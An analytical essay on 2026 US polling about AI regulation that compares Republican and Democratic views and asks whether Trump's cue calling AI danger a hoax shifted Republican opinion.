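Most Republican voters want more AI regulation than their party's leaders do. In 2026 polls, about six in ten Republicans favored it, compared with at least eight in ten Democrats. It is less clear how many Republicans would still favor more regulation if Trump campaigned hard against it. Few voters rank AI among their main concerns, and the polls from before and after he called AI danger a hoax are hard to compare.

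### Party gaps in the 2026 polls

The most detailed figures come from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320, mostly the same people, in June and July. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,604 adult citizens around the end of May, and YouGov (2026) published the party results on the pace of AI.

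Other polls followed Trump's "hoax" post of September 14. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters with no named sponsor, began the next day. AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults later that month (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Reuters and Ipsos polled registered voters for six days ending October 5, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026, *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*). The October figures on extinction come from ABC News (2026, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Stan (2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*) gives the results of a New York Times/Siena survey of 1,503 likely voters, published in September.

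| Opinion | Poll, 2026 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 66% | 71% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 24–28 | about half | about three-quarters |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 73% | 80% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | 58% | 80% |
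| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 19–23 | 59% | 88% |
| AI regulation should be stricter | Reuters/Ipsos, early October | 61% | 80% |
| Washington, rather than the states, should lead on AI rules | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20 | 47% | 57% |
| Opposes new data centers in own area | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | 54% | 69% |
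| Opposes building data centers to power AI | New York Times/Siena, September | 47% | 75% |
| Supports limits on data center construction | Reuters/Ipsos, early October | 43% | 69% |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | 24% | 40% |

On regulation, Republicans and Democrats differ most when asked about the government's performance. Republicans who say the government isn't doing enough are criticizing an administration they probably voted for, which Democrats can do more easily. Trust in the government on AI seems to depend on who runs it. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025, two months into Trump's term, in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes this pattern as a reversal.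 Part of Quinnipiac's 29-point gap therefore probably reflects opinions of Trump rather than of AI.

When Fox News (2026) asked voters in May what should come first, 77% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats chose protecting the public interest. The parties disagreed on foreign policy in the same poll, with six in ten Democrats wanting to coordinate AI rules with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanting the United States to act alone. Republican voters are therefore closer to Bannon, who wants to quarantine China, than to Sanders, who wants a treaty with it.

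Competition with China also affects how much people will give up for AI safety. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down at the risk of falling behind. Trump's voters in particular cared about keeping the lead. Most poll questions about regulation leave out this risk, so they probably overstate how many Republicans would support a rule that their leaders had attacked as a gift to Beijing.

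About half of Republicans oppose a data center near their homes, and somewhat fewer want to restrict construction in general. A quarter see a high risk of extinction from AI, an idea the president calls a hoax. Republicans are closer to Democrats on more familiar dangers. Majorities of both parties told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of AI breaking into secure computers and eliminating many jobs.

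### Preemption and the advocacy polls

The evidence on preemption is the thinnest. Annenberg's question about who should lead is neutral, but a voter can want Washington to lead and still oppose canceling state laws before Congress has passed anything. Only 15% of Republicans wanted the states to lead, the same share as among Democrats, and 37% were unsure. Some Republican officials defend state laws on principle, but few Republican voters seem to share that principle, and they may simply want rules, whoever writes them.

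Most polls that ask about preemption directly come from its opponents. The Institute for Family Studies, which was campaigning against a ban on state AI laws, found opposition in both parties in late 2025. In June 2026, *The AI Safety Majority*, a report by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates AI safety rules, ranked preemption as the weakest of the proposals it tested. The direction of these results is believable, since "blocking state safety laws" is hard to make attractive, but the size of the majorities depends heavily on how the sponsor describes the laws.

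The institute also calls partisan differences "negligible". *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports an institute result that fits this description: 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats considered AI regulation important. The description fits less well with a result reported in a Miami Herald opinion article, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, in which 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats wanted a formal government review of the most advanced models before release. That proposal is close to Hawley's testing bill, which has two Republican sponsors. Support from nearly two-thirds of Republicans is impressive by comparison, though the pollster hoped for that result.

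Quinnipiac University Poll, a neutral pollster, found something similar after the "hoax" post. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Republicans make up roughly three in ten American adults, so even if everyone who did not support the standards had been a Republican, about half of Republicans would still have supported them.

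### How party leaders shape opinion

Political scientists have good reason to doubt that such majorities are secure. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) sets out the standard theory of how leaders influence public opinion. Most people have little time to study policy, so they rely on leaders they trust. A leader's message changes someone's opinion only if that person hears and accepts it, and people more readily accept messages from their own side. A party's attentive supporters tend to move toward its leaders' position when those leaders agree. If the leaders disagree, supporters hear competing messages, so there is less reason to expect them to move together.

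It is hard to measure whether Republican voters follow party leaders, since they may agree with a Republican president simply because both are conservative. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope avoided this problem by using the fact that Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many subjects, so they could truthfully attribute either one to him. In January 2017 they asked a national sample about ten policies, including the minimum wage and abortion. They randomly assigned some people to read that Trump supported the liberal position, others to read that he supported the conservative one, and a control group to answer without any mention of him.

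The liberal cue raised Republicans' support for liberal policies by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points on average. If they had been following conservative principles, it should have had no effect or lowered their support. The conservative cue had a smaller effect, and many Republicans already held conservative views, which left less room for change. Those who followed Trump most readily in either direction were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics and, surprisingly, self-described conservatives.

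If 61% of Republicans favor stricter AI regulation and a clear cue from Trump lowered that share by 10 to 15 points, support would fall to between 46% and 51%. Republicans would then be about evenly split on regulation.

But people can still be persuaded by arguments for a policy their party leader opposes. In a 2023 experiment on 24 policy issues, Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand gave partisans arguments for a policy, told them that their own leader opposed it, or did both. The leader's position often moved people more than the arguments did, but the arguments worked about as well whether or not people were told of it. A Republican who heard both Trump's post and the warnings from AI company employees might have been influenced by both.

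Effects also vary widely by issue, so a result on the minimum wage may not hold for AI. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have randomly varied party cues on AI rules. The closest thing is the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), a May survey of 750 Republican voters for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Respondents were first told that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and 77% supported the plan.

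That is 13 points more than the share of Republicans who backed a formal review in the AI Policy Institute's poll, which did not mention Trump in the question as the Miami Herald quotes it. The polls can't show whether his name caused the difference, because ARI's question also mentioned national security, which Republicans like, and every respondent saw the same wording. An experiment could test this by leaving Trump's name out for some respondents and telling others that he opposed the plan.

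### The "hoax" post as a natural test

Without an experiment, the best substitute is to compare how much Republicans and Democrats changed between a poll taken before the post and one taken after it:

*Effect of the cue = (Republicans after − Republicans before) − (Democrats after − Democrats before)*

Subtracting the change among Democrats removes the effect of anything that influenced both parties alike, such as the news about rogue AI agents. A famous example is support for missile strikes on Syria. In Washington Post/ABC News polls, 22% of Republicans supported strikes in 2013, when Barack Obama proposed them, and 86% did in 2017, after Trump ordered some. Support among Democrats went from 38% to 37%. The formula gives 64 − (−1), or 65 points. The circumstances in 2013 and 2017 differed, but hardly by enough to explain such a change among Republicans alone.

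The table has no party figures on AI from the same pollster asking the same question before and after September 14. Two rough pairs show how misleading it can be to compare polls that differ in pollster or question.

On the pace of AI, YouGov's figures from late May and AP-NORC's from late September suggest that the Republican figure fell by about 16 points while the Democratic figure rose by about 4. The formula gives −20, which would mean the post had a large effect. But 8% of people in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 1% in YouGov's, so the two surveys probably differed in ways unrelated to Trump.

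The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, written by the pollsters, reported in late 2025 that 54% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats supported strict AI rules. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of October 2026, support was 7 points higher among Republicans and 14 points higher among Democrats, so the formula gives −7. In this pair of polls, Republican support for regulation rose after the post, and the party gap widened only because Democratic support rose more.

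The gap between the parties widens in both pairs, as it would if the cue had worked. But a backlash would also widen it, if Democrats became more worried because Trump had dismissed the danger. The formula can't distinguish between these explanations, so each party's own change needs checking as well.

Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, and the share of adults who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell from 55% to 53%. A drop of about 7 points among Republicans alone would produce that difference, but so could chance. The question was also about daily life, not the catastrophic dangers that Trump was denying.

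Annenberg's two surveys are properly matched, though both came before the post. Between them, Trump shelved his AI order and then signed a version that ruled out licensing. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats. If Republicans had been following Trump's general hostility to AI rules, their support for regulation should have fallen relative to Democrats'. Opposition to local data centers also rose, by 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats, even though Trump was promoting the industry.

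The change on regulation is small enough to be chance, but the change on data centers is not. With two separate samples the size of Annenberg's, the formula's result would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so a comparison like this could miss an effect as large as the one Barber and Pope found.

The post was also a less clear cue than it looks, because many Republicans did not know where Trump stood. *Trump and AI*, a survey conducted in the two days after the post, found that 42% of Republicans thought he put innovation first, 28% thought he put safety first, and 30% were unsure. Two weeks later he announced a safety accord with the companies, which could have confused Republicans further.

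Other Republicans sent the opposite message. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) reports that Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, called for the country to "slow down development of AI" so that the government could catch up. Axios reported that a close Trump ally running for governor of Wisconsin attacked his Democratic opponent for being too friendly to data centers. Under Zaller's theory, a president's cue should work least well when his party is divided.

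### Settled opinions or weak ones

One reading of these polls is that the partisan divide never reached voters. Republicans supported regulation in late 2025, in both of Annenberg's surveys, and again three weeks after the "hoax" post, even though the polls used different kinds of samples and different wording. The pollsters who wrote in the Cobb County Courier go further and report that party had no significant effect on opinion after they adjusted for age, income, ideology and other traits. That claim is weaker than it sounds because most conservatives are Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of what people normally mean by a party difference.

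Republicans may instead have weak opinions about AI, which look stable because nobody has pushed hard against them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people answer survey questions more or less at random because they have never thought about the subject. Annenberg's panel allows a partial check. The correlation between people's answers in spring and summer was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centers, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation. The correlation for how often people used AI, which is a matter of fact, was only 0.66, so by that standard people's expectations about AI are fairly stable. Annenberg did not publish the correlation for regulation, which would be the most useful one.

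Low priority is a bigger weakness in voters' concern about AI than instability. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about one in 13 of those who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two. Some may doubt that politicians can do anything about extinction, or expect it to happen long after more urgent problems. Others may have agreed with an alarming statement without believing it.

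The survey came before the summer's hacking incidents, so concern may have grown since. But when a pollster asked voters after the midterms why they voted as they did, AI still ranked last among their reasons.

Republicans are also less strongly concerned about AI than Democrats. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned, but only 28% of Republicans were "very concerned", compared with 49% of Democrats. Many Republicans also have no settled view of Trump's AI policy. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of his performance as president but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and most of the rest were unsure rather than opposed.

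Republican voters don't trust the Democrats much more either. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of Republicans said their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten chose neither party. When Fox News (2026) made voters pick one party in April, 84% of Republicans picked their own and 13% picked the Democrats. A Republican senator who votes against AI rules may disappoint many of his voters, but few of them are likely to stop supporting him because of it.

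The first reading is better supported as a description of what Republicans believed in 2026. Trump had opposed AI rules since 2023, and most of his voters still wanted more of them. The second better predicts how those voters would act, since they gave their leaders little reason to fear them on frontier AI. Data centers are the exception, because the share of Republicans who *strongly* opposed one in their area rose from 24% to 36% between Annenberg's two surveys. A Republican official therefore took a greater political risk by approving a data center than by blocking a bill to test AI models.
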